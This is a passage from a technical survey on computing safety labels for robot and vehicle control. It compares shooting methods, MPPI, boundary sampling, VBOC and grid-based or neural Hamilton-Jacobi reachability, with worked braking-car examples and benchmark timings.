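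The only unknowns are the controls. For a 3-second plan with the braking car and intervals of 0.2 seconds, there are 15 of them. The weakness is that an early control affects everything after it, so a small change in the guess can have a very large effect at the end. Diehl and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has one state variable,

dx/dt = (1 + x)x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 1.

The viability kernel ends at x = 0.618, because above that value the growth term exceeds 1 and no allowed control can stop x from rising. The solver started from x₀ = 0.05 with all controls at zero, and the simulated state reached about 22 by the end of the horizon at t = 3. With a horizon of 3.05, the state would have become infinite and the simulation would have failed. Single shooting still solved the problem with the horizon of 3, in seven iterations.

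### Multiple shooting

Direct multiple shooting, which Bock and Plitt introduced in 1984, cuts the long simulation into short ones. The solver guesses a state s_i at the start of each interval as well as a control q_i, and simulates every interval separately. Write x_i(t; s_i, q_i) for the piece that starts from s_i. The pieces form one trajectory only if

s₀ = x₀ and s_{i+1} = x_i(t_{i+1}; s_i, q_i) for every i.

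These continuity constraints join the end of each piece to the start of the next. For the car with intervals of 0.2 seconds, they are

d_{i+1} = d_i − 0.2v_i − 0.02q_i, v_{i+1} = v_i + 0.2q_i.

The solver adjusts states and controls together and closes the gaps as it iterates. Each piece is short, so errors have little time to grow, and multiple shooting solved the unstable example in three iterations. The user can also choose the initial states directly, for instance along a path that passes an obstacle on a particular side.

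More intervals mean more unknowns, and the best number of intervals is still an open question. *Adaptive Multiple Shooting Strategy* (2026) studies it on 40 benchmark problems. A related method, collocation, replaces the simulations with algebraic equations between neighbouring states. *Direct multiple shooting and direct collocation perform similarly in biomechanical predictive simulations* (Bailly and Begon, 2023) compared the two on five problems with 100 initial guesses and found that no single method was best throughout.

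Every iterate of single shooting is a trajectory of the model, so even if the solver stops early, the oracle can keep any iterate that meets the constraints. If multiple shooting stops early, its solution may still have gaps, in which case it is not a trajectory. From State B (10 m, 7 m/s), gaps adding up to 2.25 m would be enough to make an impossible stop look possible. The oracle should therefore simulate the solution's controls from x₀ in one run and check that run.

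Diehl and colleagues used multiple shooting to move a five-jointed robot arm from the ground to a shelf as fast as possible. The model has ten state variables, far too many for a grid. The solver started from a straight line between the first and last pose, which the arm could not follow, and took about 130 iterations and 20 seconds on a Pentium 4. The motion lasts 0.15 seconds and ends at rest. This nearly provides a source of safe pairs, but the obstacle constraints only keep the hand clear of the floor and the arm's own base. An oracle would also have to check the other links.

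### The same solver inside MPC

Many MPC programs use multiple shooting to solve each planning problem, so the oracle names "safe MPC" and "obstacle-aware shooting" overlap. The two differ in terminal conditions and replanning, not in numerical method. Safe MPC includes a terminal set, which gives recursive feasibility, and solves the problem again at every step. In a shooting problem, the trajectory may end anywhere unless the user adds a terminal condition.

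An oracle that computes labels in advance does not need to replan. If its shooting problem has the same constraints and terminal set as an MPC problem, the same plans and pairs qualify for both problems.

A real-time controller may also stop optimizing earlier than an oracle should. Diehl and colleagues describe a scheme that performs one SQP iteration per control step, starting from the previous solution. This often works well for control because the next iteration can correct the remaining error. A stored label isn't corrected this way, so the oracle should let the solver converge or verify the result by simulation.

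### Obstacles as constraints and as penalties

The direct way to include obstacles is to require a clearance at each check time t_i,

l(x(t_i)) ≥ m,

where l is the signed distance to the failure set and m ≥ 0 is a margin. Many programs instead add a penalty to the cost, such as ρ times the squared depth of any collision. This keeps the problem solvable from every guess, but a solution then no longer implies that the path is clear.

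Suppose the car brakes at a constant rate a from State A (10 m, 6 m/s), and the program minimises a² + ρe², where e is how far past the wall the car stops. Braking at 1.8 m/s² would stop it exactly at the wall. With ρ = 1, the optimum is about 1.75 m/s², and the car stops 0.30 m past the wall. With ρ = 100, it stops 3 mm past the wall. No finite ρ brings e to zero, because for a small enough e, the penalty ρe² is smaller than the reduction in a² from braking more gently.

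A penalty proportional to e does better. In this example, any weight above 0.65 makes the car stop at the wall. However, the required weight depends on the problem and the starting state, and from State B no weight is enough. The solver still converges from State B, but to full braking that ends 2.25 m past the wall.

Penalties can guide the search, but the proof has to come from a separate check that the returned trajectory is clear.

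### What one converged trajectory proves

A trajectory from a shooting method is a safe continuation from its own start if

- it follows the dynamics without gaps and uses only allowed controls;
- it stays outside the failure set at every moment, including between the check times;
- it ends at rest, with a control that can hold the system there, or in another controlled-invariant set.

Every state-control pair along the trajectory is then safe, as with an MPC plan. The proof assumes a model without disturbances and covers only states on this trajectory. Covering a state a few centimetres away requires a separate solve or a tube around the plan.

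As with MPC, a plan can pass every check and still go through an obstacle between two of them. At 6 m/s, with checks every 0.5 seconds, a car moves 3 m between checks. A car modeled as a point can therefore be 1 m in front of a 1 m thick obstacle at one check and 1 m behind it at the next.

Requiring a clearance of 1.5 m at each check closes the gap. Every moment lies within 0.25 seconds of a check, and in that time the car moves at most 1.5 m, so it cannot get inside an obstacle. In general, a sufficient margin is

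m = v_max Δt/2,

where v_max is the highest speed and Δt the time between checks.

A fixed margin reduces coverage because it can reject safe states. From State A, the car can stop 1 m from the wall at best, so a margin of 1.5 m rejects State A even though it is safe. The margin can instead depend on the highest speed within each interval. In the last half second of the stop, the car slows from 1 m/s to zero, so a margin of 0.25 m is enough and State A is accepted.

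Checking more often also reduces the margin, which falls to 0.3 m at 6 m/s with checks every 0.1 seconds. Diehl and colleagues point out that the check times can be closer together than the control intervals, so checking more often does not require more control variables.

### Why a failed solve proves nothing

Like the MPC solvers described earlier, shooting solvers search near their initial guess. They usually end at a local optimum, which is better than all nearby plans but possibly worse than a distant one. If the initial guess passes a tree on the left, small corrections will not move the path to the right, because the paths in between hit the tree. If a second obstacle blocks the left side, the solver may fail even though the right side is clear.

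A path straight through the centre of a round post is an especially poor initial guess. By symmetry, a small turn to either side changes the clearance by the same amount, so the first derivative of clearance with respect to steering is zero and doesn't indicate which way to turn. A row of ten posts can be passed in up to 1,024 combinations of left and right, and the solver may need an initial guess close to one that works.

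A solve may therefore fail just because the guess was poor or the terminal set was too small. Trying more guesses reduces the number of missed safe states, but it cannot prove that no control signal works.

Didier, Choi and colleagues measured how common such failures can be in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026). They simulated a car with four state variables driving through a cluttered field from 100 random starts to random goals. An MPC that used SQP collided in 71% of runs and reached the goal in 26%. Their own method, which gave SQP better initial guesses, never collided. An oracle that labelled the starts of the MPC's failed runs unsafe would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

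### The path planner cited as an oracle

Lutkus and colleagues cite *Multiple Shooting Approach for Finding Approximately Shortest Paths for Autonomous Robots* (An and Le, 2022) as their one example of obstacle-aware shooting. In a setting similar to theirs, a robot with a limited range of vision looks for a goal among unknown polygonal obstacles. At each stop, it marks directions that look open and ranks them by their distance and angle to the goal. When the best one is back near a place the robot has already left, the algorithm looks for a short path there through the space the robot has already seen.

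That space is represented by an ordered sequence of line segments that the path must cross. The method works as follows:

1. Choose some of the segments as cutting segments and place one "shooting point" on each.
2. Join neighbouring shooting points by the shortest path that crosses the segments between them in order.
3. Check whether the pieces meet at an acceptable angle at each shooting point.
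4. Where they do not, slide the point along its segment to shorten the path, and repeat from step 2.

An and Le prove that if the angle condition holds at every shooting point, the result is the shortest path across the sequence. Otherwise the lengths of successive paths converge. They also prove that the shortest path across the prepared segments avoids the obstacles.

The algorithm returns a polyline, a chain of line segments in the plane, with no dynamics, speeds or controls. It is called "multiple shooting" because it joins pieces at adjustable points, but no piece simulates a system. The algorithm therefore does not return state-action pairs and does not meet Lutkus and colleagues' definition of a safety oracle.

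The conversion is easy for a robot that can move in any direction and stop instantly. Each point on the path, together with the direction of travel, gives a safe pair, because the robot can follow the path and then stop. The Dubins car cannot follow the path, since it cannot turn a sharp corner or stop. A car with momentum could follow it slowly, but an additional program would have to choose the speeds and prove that the car can brake in time. Shortest paths also tend to touch the corners of obstacles, so a robot with any width needs enlarged obstacles in the map.

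An and Le tested path planning, not safe control. Over 18 runs on six maps, their method solved the shortest-path subproblems in 64% less time than an older technique, but total running time fell by only 2.9%. The robot travelled a 17% shorter distance than when it retraced the paths stored in its map. Later work by An, Binh and colleagues also computes a path.

An oracle can still use such a path to supply the initial states for dynamic multiple shooting and so determine the side on which the solver passes each obstacle.

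### Random shooting

Random shooting tries many control sequences instead of improving one. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a widely used version:

1. Take a nominal control sequence u_nom, often the previous plan shifted by one step.
2. Add random noise δu_j to it to make M different sequences.
3. Simulate each sequence and compute its total cost S_j.
4. Combine them into the new plan

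u = u_nom + Σ w_j δu_j / Σ w_j, with w_j = exp(−S_j/λ).

5. Apply the first action and start again from the new state.

The temperature λ determines how much more weight MPPI gives to lower-cost sequences. If two sequences have costs of 10 and 12, the lower-cost one gets 88% of the weight at λ = 1 and 55% at λ = 10. MPPI needs no derivatives and can sample paths on both sides of an obstacle at once.

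Step 4 can turn safe samples into an unsafe plan, since it may average a path to the left of a tree with one to the right. Lowering λ does not help when the two cost the same. Didier and colleagues explain the problem by proving that the MPPI update minimises

Σ w_j ‖u − (u_nom + δu_j)‖²

over all u, with no constraints. The obstacles can affect the weights, but nothing requires the average to avoid them.

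If several control sequences each stop the car safely before the wall, their average does too, because the car's position depends linearly on its controls and the region in front of the wall is convex. The average can be unsafe when an obstacle has free space on both sides or when the dynamics are nonlinear.

An oracle can test each simulated sequence separately, without using the average, and keep those that avoid the obstacles and end in a terminal set. Each kept sequence provides a list of safe state-action pairs, and together the sequences can show several safe actions for the same starting state.

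Random sequences seldom succeed near the edge of the kernel. From State A, if each sample holds one acceleration drawn uniformly from −2 to 2 m/s², one in 20 stops the car before the wall. If each sample draws a new acceleration every 0.2 seconds for 3 seconds, fewer than one in 100 billion leaves the car able to stop in time. Sampling around a good nominal plan greatly raises the odds, but it requires finding that plan first.

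### Guarding MPPI with reachability and SQP

Didier and colleagues' method, ReSQ-MPPI, combines random shooting with the other approaches:

1. Before the run, a reachability solver computes a value function on a grid for a simple model of the car.
2. MPPI samples control sequences. When a sampled action would take the simple model out of its safe set, the program replaces it with the safest action.
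3. SQP looks for the plan closest to the weighted average that also satisfies the constraints of the full model and ends in a terminal set. It uses the average as its initial guess.
4. The result, shifted by one step, becomes the nominal sequence for the next round of sampling.

Step 3 works like a predictive safety filter, but it applies to the whole plan instead of only the first action. In some tests, step 3 minimised the driving cost instead and used the average only as a starting point.

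The simple model has four state variables, few enough to compute a value function on a grid. The full model adds tyre forces and actuator delays and has eight, which is too many. For the full model, Didier and colleagues used the simple model's value function as an extra cost during sampling instead of using it to replace actions.

The table compares ReSQ-MPPI with MPC solved by SQP alone and with DualGuard-MPPI, an earlier method that uses the value function but not SQP. The field test used 100 start-goal pairs, and each racing test used 50 obstacle arrangements. Each entry gives the success rate, then the collision rate.

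| Test | MPC with SQP | DualGuard-MPPI | ReSQ-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered field, 4 state variables | 26%, 71% | 91%, 0% | 96%, 0% |
| Racing, 4 state variables | 32%, 68% | 96%, 4% | 100%, 0% |
| Racing, 8 state variables | 42%, 58% | not reported | 98%, 0% |

MPPI without the guard completed no laps with the eight-variable model. Passing the SQP result back to the sampler also mattered, since ReSQ-MPPI without this step still collided in 8% of runs in that test.

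The tests showed no collisions, but this does not prove that the method always avoids them. Solving the problem with hard constraints and a valid terminal set would give a plan that is safe at each time step, though not necessarily between steps. In the tests, however, the solver could violate the constraints for a penalty, and the controller reused the previous plan when the solver found no feasible one. The value function is also for a simpler car model than the one in the eight-variable test. An oracle could use the same combination of methods to find good initial guesses, then accept only plans that pass a strict check on the full model.

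### Indirect shooting

Single and multiple shooting first divide time into intervals and then optimise. Indirect shooting derives conditions that an optimal trajectory must satisfy, then searches for a trajectory that satisfies them. The conditions come from Pontryagin's maximum principle, which adds a costate p with one component for each state variable. Roughly, p measures how a small change in the state affects the best achievable cost. When the cost is travel time, the conditions are

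dx/dt = f(x, u),

dp/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ p,

u = argmax over v in U of p · f(x, v).

The state at the start is known, but the costate is not. The method is then:

1. Guess p(0) and the travel time T.
2. Simulate x and p together, choosing u by the maximisation at every moment.
3. Compare the end of the run with the required final state. In the usual case, p · f must also equal 1 there.
4. Correct p(0) and T, and repeat.

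For n state variables, there are n + 1 unknowns, however long the trajectory is. For the car, the costate equations are dp_d/dt = 0 and dp_v/dt = p_d, and the control is 2 when p_v is positive and −2 when it is negative. Since p_v changes linearly with time, the car switches between full acceleration and full braking at most once.

The fastest way to get from State A to a stop at the wall is to accelerate for 0.08 seconds and then brake for 3.08 seconds. The correct guess for the costates is p_d = −0.162 and p_v(0) = 0.013. With p_v(0) = 0.05 instead, the car switches to braking too late and stops 2.9 m past the wall. A good guess is hard to make because an engineer can't read a costate off a map, unlike a position or speed.

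This example also shows that labels depend on the objective. Full acceleration is the correct first action for the fastest stop, but it is safe from State A only if the controller holds it for at most 0.08 seconds.

Obstacles make indirect shooting harder because the optimality conditions change when a trajectory runs along an obstacle. Diehl and colleagues note that when the order of these contacts changes, the problem usually needs a completely new setup. This is one reason direct methods are much more common in practice.

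### Sampling the edge of the safe set

The maximum principle is more useful when the search starts at the obstacle. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, use it to generate states from which the system can only just avoid failure. Let h(x) ≥ 0 describe the states outside the failure set. A trajectory that only just stays there touches the surface h = 0 without crossing it, so its velocity at that moment must run along the surface. At the time T of contact, this gives

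h(x_T) = 0, p_T = ∇h(x_T), p_T · f(x_T, u_T) = 0.

Dallas and colleagues prove these conditions for trajectories that satisfy the maximum principle and can continue smoothly without leaving the safe side. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw random states from the region outside the failure set.
2. Move each one by gradient descent to a point that satisfies the contact conditions.
3. Integrate the state and costate equations backwards in time from that point, choosing u by the maximisation.

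For the braking car, h = d and p_T = (1, 0). The last condition becomes −v = 0, so the car reaches the wall at a standstill. p_v is negative backward in time, which means full braking. After s seconds of backward integration, v = 2s and d = s². These states satisfy d = v²/4, so the method traces the exact edge of the kernel with one simulation and no trajectory optimisation. At s = 3, it pairs the state at 9 m and 6 m/s with full braking. VBOC instead solves optimal control problems to find states on the boundary.

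In general, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the method produces candidates. Two things can go wrong:

- The system may touch the surface and be unable to stay clear afterwards. Suppose a Dubins car with a turning radius of 0.25 is inside a round room of radius 0.2. It can touch the wall while moving along it, but it cannot turn tightly enough to stay inside.
- A trajectory traced far enough back may leave the edge of the kernel. When a vehicle can pass a post on either side, the paths that just graze its left and right sides cross in front of it. Further back, each path runs through states from which the other side offers more room.

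When there are several obstacles, the backward path from one may also pass through another. An oracle should therefore check each candidate with a forward simulation that includes what happens after contact. It can also start the backward integration from a surface slightly in front of the obstacle, which leaves room for errors. For the car, a surface 0.5 m from the wall gives the curve d = v²/4 + 0.5.

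Dallas and colleagues used the states but not the actions. They shifted the states sideways at random by up to 10 cm to get states on both sides of the edge. They then trained a neural network on these states to approximate a reachability value function. The system was a racing car with eight state variables on an oval track with 3 m of road on either side of the centreline. In each training set, 60% of the states came from near the boundary and 40% from the interior. For the comparison networks, the 60% came from uniform boundary sampling.

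After 30,000 training epochs, the sampling method reduced the failure rate of a network with two hidden layers from 66% to 30%. With three hidden layers, the rate fell only from 50% to 45%. The difference shrank with longer training, and the failure rate eventually reached about 8%. Sampling by the maximum principle also reduced failures over longer horizons, from 35% to 16% at 4.5 seconds and from 47% to 36% at 6 seconds.

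A second measure was the overlap between the learned safe set and a reference set, which is the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. It rose from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller network after 30,000 epochs, and from 0.72 to 0.75 for the larger network after 70,000 epochs. Nobody can compute the exact safe set for this car, so the reference was another neural network, trained for longer on more data. The overlap therefore measures agreement with that network and does not count false-safe labels.

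The team also tested a learned filter on a real car while a driver tried to race around the oval. The filter computed its corrections in about 3 milliseconds, changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians and slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the turns. The car stayed on the track, whereas it ran off in a simulation of one turn with the driver's own commands.

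## Numerical comparisons of computing cost and coverage

Dallas and colleagues trace the edge of the viability kernel backwards from the obstacle. In *VBOC*, La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete introduce viability-boundary optimal control (VBOC), which finds the edge by forward optimisation instead. They also time it against two other methods on one computer.

### Maximising the initial speed

An ordinary shooting problem fixes the whole starting state and looks for a plan that brings the system to rest. VBOC fixes only part of the starting state. For a robot arm, it works as follows:

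1. Draw random joint angles and a random direction for the joint velocity.
2. Leave the initial speed in that direction free, and find the highest one from which some plan respects all limits and ends at rest.
3. Lengthen the horizon and solve again until the speed stops rising.
4. Store the initial state.

For the braking car 9 m from the wall, the highest safe speed is 6 m/s with full braking, which lies exactly on the safe set's boundary, v²/4 = d. A 2-second horizon would give only 4 m/s, which is safe but lower than necessary.

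La Rocca and colleagues conclude that even a locally optimal solution starts on the boundary of the kernel. If it started inside, a slightly higher speed in the same direction would also be in the kernel, so the arm could still come to rest from it. That start would score better, so the original solution would not be optimal. They assume that the system can come to rest from every state in the kernel, which holds for most robot arms but not for the Dubins car.

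The argument is incomplete when there are obstacles, because the plan for the faster start may be very different from the present plan, and a local optimum only has to be better than nearby plans. Suppose a drone flies at constant speed towards a panel 2 m wide and 10 m away, aimed 0.2 m left of the panel's centre. It can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² and can brake only after passing the panel. It can pass on the left at up to 11.2 m/s and on the right at up to 9.1 m/s. A solver that starts from a right-hand guess settles at 9.1 m/s, well inside the kernel. The plan it finds is still safe, so this error reduces coverage but doesn't produce a false-safe label.

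VBOC never treats a failed solve as evidence that a state is unsafe. Each stored state also comes with a complete plan, so an oracle could keep the plan's state-action pairs, although VBOC uses only the states.

One solve can yield several boundary states. The program raises the initial speed by a tiny amount and simulates the same controls again. The faster start lies outside the kernel, and no control can bring the system back into the kernel before it breaks a constraint. The nearby original run must therefore be on the boundary for as long as the faster run stays within the limits. For the car, the whole stopping trajectory from 9 m lies on the boundary.

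The method also needs less data because a robot arm that can stop safely from some velocity can also stop from any lower speed in the same direction, by following the same path in slow motion. The torques needed lie between the original torques and those that hold the arm still against gravity, so they stay within the limits if the motors can hold every pose. The maximum safe speed for each pose and direction therefore describes the whole kernel, and a network can learn it by regression without any unsafe examples. For the car, the function to learn is 2√d.

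### The pendulum comparison

The first baseline was active learning, which trains a classifier on states that a solver has labelled and uses it to choose the next states to label. The second was a neural form of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In each round, it solves a one-step problem at every sample and fits a new network to the results.

La Rocca and colleagues tested all three on pendulums with one, two and three joints. Their computer had 32 AMD Ryzen 9 processors, 30 of which solved optimisation problems in parallel, and a GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card (GPU). The table gives the root-mean-square error in the maximum safe speed, in rad/s.

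| State variables | VBOC | Active learning | Neural reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.269 | 0.600 |
| 6 | 0.175 | 0.369 | 4.0 |

With two state variables, the methods took 13, 22 and 117 seconds. With four variables, neural reachability took 58 minutes on 20⁴ samples. With six variables, VBOC needed less than half an hour to match what active learning achieved in six hours. To finish in that time, neural reachability could use only 12 samples per axis, and its error was 4.0 rad/s, which is large for joints with a speed limit of 10 rad/s.

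These results are weak evidence about reachability on a grid, because the neural method passes each network's errors on to the next and a level-set solver does not. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, timed a standard grid library on a CPU. It took 0.04 seconds on a problem with the braking car's dynamics and 10.8 seconds on a pursuit game with four state variables. The systems and horizons differ from those in the pendulum tests, but these differences can hardly explain gaps of 3,000 and 300 times. VBOC's advantage over grids begins at about six variables, where a grid with 51 points per axis already holds 17.6 billion values.

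The test also favoured VBOC because the test states came from VBOC's own optimisation procedure. If that procedure stopped at poor local optima, the training and test data would share the error and the score would not reflect it. VBOC's network also predicts the tested quantity directly, whereas the other methods' classifiers needed a search for the speed at which their output changed.

A further weakness of the error measure for judging an oracle is that it treats a speed that is too low, which reduces coverage, the same as one that is too high, which gives a false-safe label. With six state variables, VBOC's error on the test states was twice its error on the training states, so the network had not generalised well. The only constraints were limits on joint angles, speeds and torques, and the test included no obstacles.

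### Obstacles and terminal sets

Later work uses the learned speed limit φ as a constraint in MPC. A state counts as safe if the arm's joint speed is at most (1 − α)φ, where α is a margin for the network's error. The resulting set is only approximately controlled-invariant, so the usual proof of recursive feasibility fails.

*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) changes where in the plan the safe-set constraint applies. If the last plan entered the safe set at some moment, the next plan must enter it at the same moment, which is always possible with an exact model. The controller also tries to end each plan in the set, and when it succeeds, it moves the required moment further ahead. If it keeps failing, it follows a separate plan that brings the arm to rest.

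*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) solves one problem for each possible entry step and uses the plan that is in the set at the latest step. In 500 simulated runs with a three-joint arm, this method completed up to 21% more tasks than the receding constraint.

Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to VBOC in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*. Their version discards random poses that collide, fixes the horizon at 45 steps and keeps only the first state of each solution. This spreads the data more evenly but needs more solves. The data cover only the states from which the arm can stop within 45 steps.

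For four joints, or eight state variables, generating 600,000 boundary states took about 10 hours on a 32-core machine, or roughly 1.9 core-seconds per state. For five joints, generating 1.2 million states took about 72 hours. Even these datasets are sparse. The boundary for four joints has seven dimensions, so 600,000 states correspond to fewer than seven per axis.

The data and the network are also specific to one arrangement of obstacles. To test different obstacle margins without retraining the network for each one, Lunardi and colleagues changed the obstacles in the simulator but not in the controller.

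To see how far the learned sets were from being controlled-invariant, they sampled 100,000 states near each boundary. The solver found no way to stay in the set from 0.91% of these states with four joints and 0.72% with five. Their proof for the parallel-constraint controller needs only a weaker condition, which lets the system leave the set for a limited time. Under that condition, failures fell to 0.02% and 0.07%. The solver may have missed solutions in some cases, so these figures may overstate the problem. They are still not zero, so the proofs do not apply to the sets as computed.

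In 400 simulated runs with four joints, the receding-constraint controller failed in less than 2% of runs once the margin α exceeded 30%. Its tracking cost was then about 18% above the optimum, compared with about 15% for small margins. A controller that required every plan to end at a standstill never failed, but its tracking cost was always more than 30% above the optimum. With no terminal condition and a 15-step horizon, almost 70% of runs failed.

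The margin reduces coverage much more than it worsens tracking. With α = 30%, the range of safe velocities at each pose shrinks to 70% in each of four dimensions, which leaves 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the learned set's volume. The margin removes the fast states near the boundary.

### Choosing which states to label

The active-learning method in the pendulum tests came from Chakrabarty, Danielson and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Estimating Reachable Sets for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*. Their oracle returns only a verdict on a state, for instance whether an MPC problem has a solution there. The method starts with a large pool of unlabelled states and a classifier trained on a few labelled ones. If the classifier gives a state probability p of being safe, its uncertainty is

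−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 at p = 0.99. The program builds a batch one state at a time, each time adding the state that most increases the batch's score. The score combines this uncertainty with a term that discourages states similar to those already labelled. The oracle labels the batch, the classifier trains again, and the cycle repeats. This step-by-step choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible batch score. That is a guarantee about the score, not about the accuracy of the learned set.

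In a test with two state variables, only 8 of the first 105 labelled states were feasible. After active learning added ten batches of 100, the feasible share was close to half, because the method had concentrated on the boundary between feasible and infeasible states. A classifier trained on these 1,105 labels scored 0.957 on a measure where 1 is perfect, against 0.905 for one trained on 10,000 random labels. Active learning added less than 4 seconds of training time. If each label took 10 ms, using 8,895 fewer labels would save 89 seconds.

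Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured coverage, on a system with three state variables and a fixed controller. They used 2,500 labels and tightened the learned set until it contained none of the known unsafe states. The tightened set had a volume of 1.38, compared with 1.55 for a reference set from 100,000 simulations, a coverage of about 89%. Both volumes are estimates based on the outer shapes of the sets.

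A solver that takes little compute but sometimes errs can replace an exact, compute-heavy one for part of the work. The method first runs both on the same states to learn where their results differ. It then accepts the approximate solver's result where it predicts the two will match, reverses that result where it predicts they will differ, and runs the exact solver only where the prediction is uncertain.

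The test used a discrete-time system that, like the braking car, had two state variables and one control. The faster solver was iterative and capped at 1,000 iterations. In the second phase, the slower solver labelled only 100 of 500 states, which saved 80% of its queries. However, the first phase had already queried both solvers on at least 1,200 states, so the saving over both phases was less than a quarter. Chakrabarty and colleagues assume that learning the disagreement region takes fewer labels than learning the safe set, but in this test it took more. The scheme is worthwhile if many more labels follow in the same environment.

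Reversing a verdict is also risky for an oracle, because an error in the learned disagreement region can change a correct "unsafe" label to a false "safe" one. When the faster solver returns a plan, a quick simulation can check it. The slower solver is then needed only where the faster one finds no valid plan.

### Current run times

Grid solvers have become much faster. Shih and colleagues cited a computation with four state variables that took three days. The reachability step in Lutkus and colleagues' Dubins-car study, which had three state variables, took 2.45 seconds. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation GPU, and compared it with the standard library on the same card, using single precision for both.

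| State variables | Grid | Weekly and Bayen | Standard library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200² | 6.8 ms | 86 ms |
| 3 | 51³ | 8.9 ms | 52 ms |
| 3 | 101³ | 102 ms | 804 ms |
| 4 | 31⁴ | 16 ms | 150 ms |
| 4 | 51⁴ | 222 ms | 3,885 ms |

On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough for a robot to carry, the three-variable problem took about 15 ms with 41 points per axis. A GPU helps less on small problems. *LevelSetPy* (2025) reports an 89% gain over a CPU for a pursuit game between two rockets, but little gain for a system with two state variables, because the time spent moving data to the GPU offsets the benefit.

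These times are for fixed horizons, such as 2 seconds in the three-variable problem. The computation for an oracle has to continue until the value function stops changing, which can take longer.

Numerical settings also affect which states the solver marks as safe. In the four-variable game, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe region was at first 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the library's. Most of the difference came from how each program extrapolated values at the edge of the grid, and the rest from the amount of smoothing. With matching settings, the two agreed to within 0.6%. Because the unsafe region in this game reached the edge of the grid, an oracle should use a grid that extends beyond the unsafe region.

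Optimisers take milliseconds even with many more state variables. Fontanari and colleagues kept each control step below 4 ms with six state variables. Lunardi and colleagues' receding-constraint controller completed 99% of solves in less than 4.8 ms with eight state variables, and in less than 8.3 ms on a real arm with twelve. These optimisation problems have the structure of multiple shooting, so the times apply to both model predictive control and shooting methods.

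However, each of these solves performs only one iteration, so its result needs a separate check before it is stored as a label. The extra time for a full solve depends on the problem. Full solves took 12 to 35 ms in Clement and colleagues' tests and 114 ms on average in De Baecke and colleagues' pendulum problem. For the plan that brings the arm to rest, Lunardi and colleagues found that a single iteration, averaging 1.7 ms, aborted as many tasks safely as a fully converged solve.

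### When a grid pays for itself

A grid has a high fixed cost and almost no cost per label, while an optimiser has little fixed cost but pays for every solve. If a grid solution takes 17 seconds and an optimisation takes 10 ms, the two cost the same at

17 / 0.01 = 1,700 optimisations.

Beyond that number, the grid is cheaper until the obstacles change.

The measured times put the break-even point much lower for small systems. At 10 ms per optimisation, Weekly and Bayen's solution on the 51⁴ grid takes as long as 22 optimisations. The standard library takes as long as 390 optimisations on the same GPU and 1,080 on a CPU, where it runs for 10.8 seconds. Weekly and Bayen's solver handles at most four state variables. If it could handle a fifth with 51 points, the number of grid values would grow 51-fold, and at the same speed per value the solver would need at least 11 seconds, the time taken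 by 1,100 optimisations.

Three things can shift this balance towards optimisation:

- **Parallel processors.** With 30 cores, 51,000 optimisations fit into 17 seconds.
- **Several pairs per plan.** At 21 safe pairs per 20-step plan, 1,700 plans yield 35,700 pairs, though these cover less of the kernel than as many separate starts.
- **Sampling only the boundary.** At 100 samples per axis, filling a region with three state variables takes a million starts, or 2.8 hours at 10 ms each. Its boundary takes about 10,000, or 100 seconds. A grid with 101 points per axis still needs only 0.1 seconds.

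When the map changes, the grid needs at least a local update, while a stored plan needs only a collision check along its path. If the plan is still clear, all its pairs remain safe. The check is unnecessary if the robot treats unscanned space as blocked and a scan only adds free space. The oracle still has to solve for starts in the new free space, because the old plans do not cover it.

For a robot that scans often, the number of labels per scan matters more than the total. With four state variables and 200 new solves per scan, optimisation takes 2 seconds on one core and the fast grid solver takes 0.22 seconds. With eight state variables, the grid solver is not an option, and VBOC's 10 hours of preparation make sense only if the obstacles stay in place. Separate optimisations can start immediately.

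The table compares the three methods. It lists VBOC separately because VBOC uses shooting to prepare a whole environment in advance. Optimiser times are per solve, and each solve can supply many pairs.

| Method | Cost per environment | Cost per pair | State variables reached | Part of the kernel covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid | 0.1 s for three variables and 0.2 s for four on a GPU; about 11 s for four on a CPU | One interpolation and a choice of action | 4 in the fast solver, about 6 in general | All of it inside the grid, less a margin for numerical error |
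| Safe MPC | None with a standstill terminal set; hours with a learned one | 4 to 8 ms for one iteration, often 12 to 114 ms for a full solve, shared among the plan's pairs | 12 on a real arm | States from which the solver finds a plan into the terminal set within the horizon |
| Obstacle-aware shooting | None | As for MPC, plus a simulation to check the plan | 10 or more | States along the plans found, which depend on the starts and initial guesses |
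| VBOC | 10 h for eight variables, 72 h for ten | About 1.9 core-seconds per boundary state with eight variables | 10 with obstacles | Boundary at the sampled poses and directions; a network fills in the rest, less its margin |

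## Neural value functions and the checks applied to them

A grid becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. A neural network can store an approximate value function V for many more, because its size does not have to grow exponentially with the number of variables. However, the network satisfies the reachability equation only approximately, so an oracle that uses it needs a way to check its labels.

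### DeepReach

Bansal and Tomlin introduced DeepReach in 2021. Its network takes a state x and a horizon τ and returns an estimate of V(x, τ). Training needs no solved examples, because the equation itself supplies the error signal. At a random state and horizon, the program computes the network's derivatives and evaluates

e = min{ r, l(x) − V }, where r = H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂τ.

Both r and e are called residuals. The exact V makes e zero, so the program adjusts the network to reduce the average size of e.

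A later version writes the value function as V(x, τ) = l(x) + τN(x, τ), where N is the network's output. At τ = 0, V equals l(x) for any network weights, so the starting condition holds exactly and needs no term in the loss.

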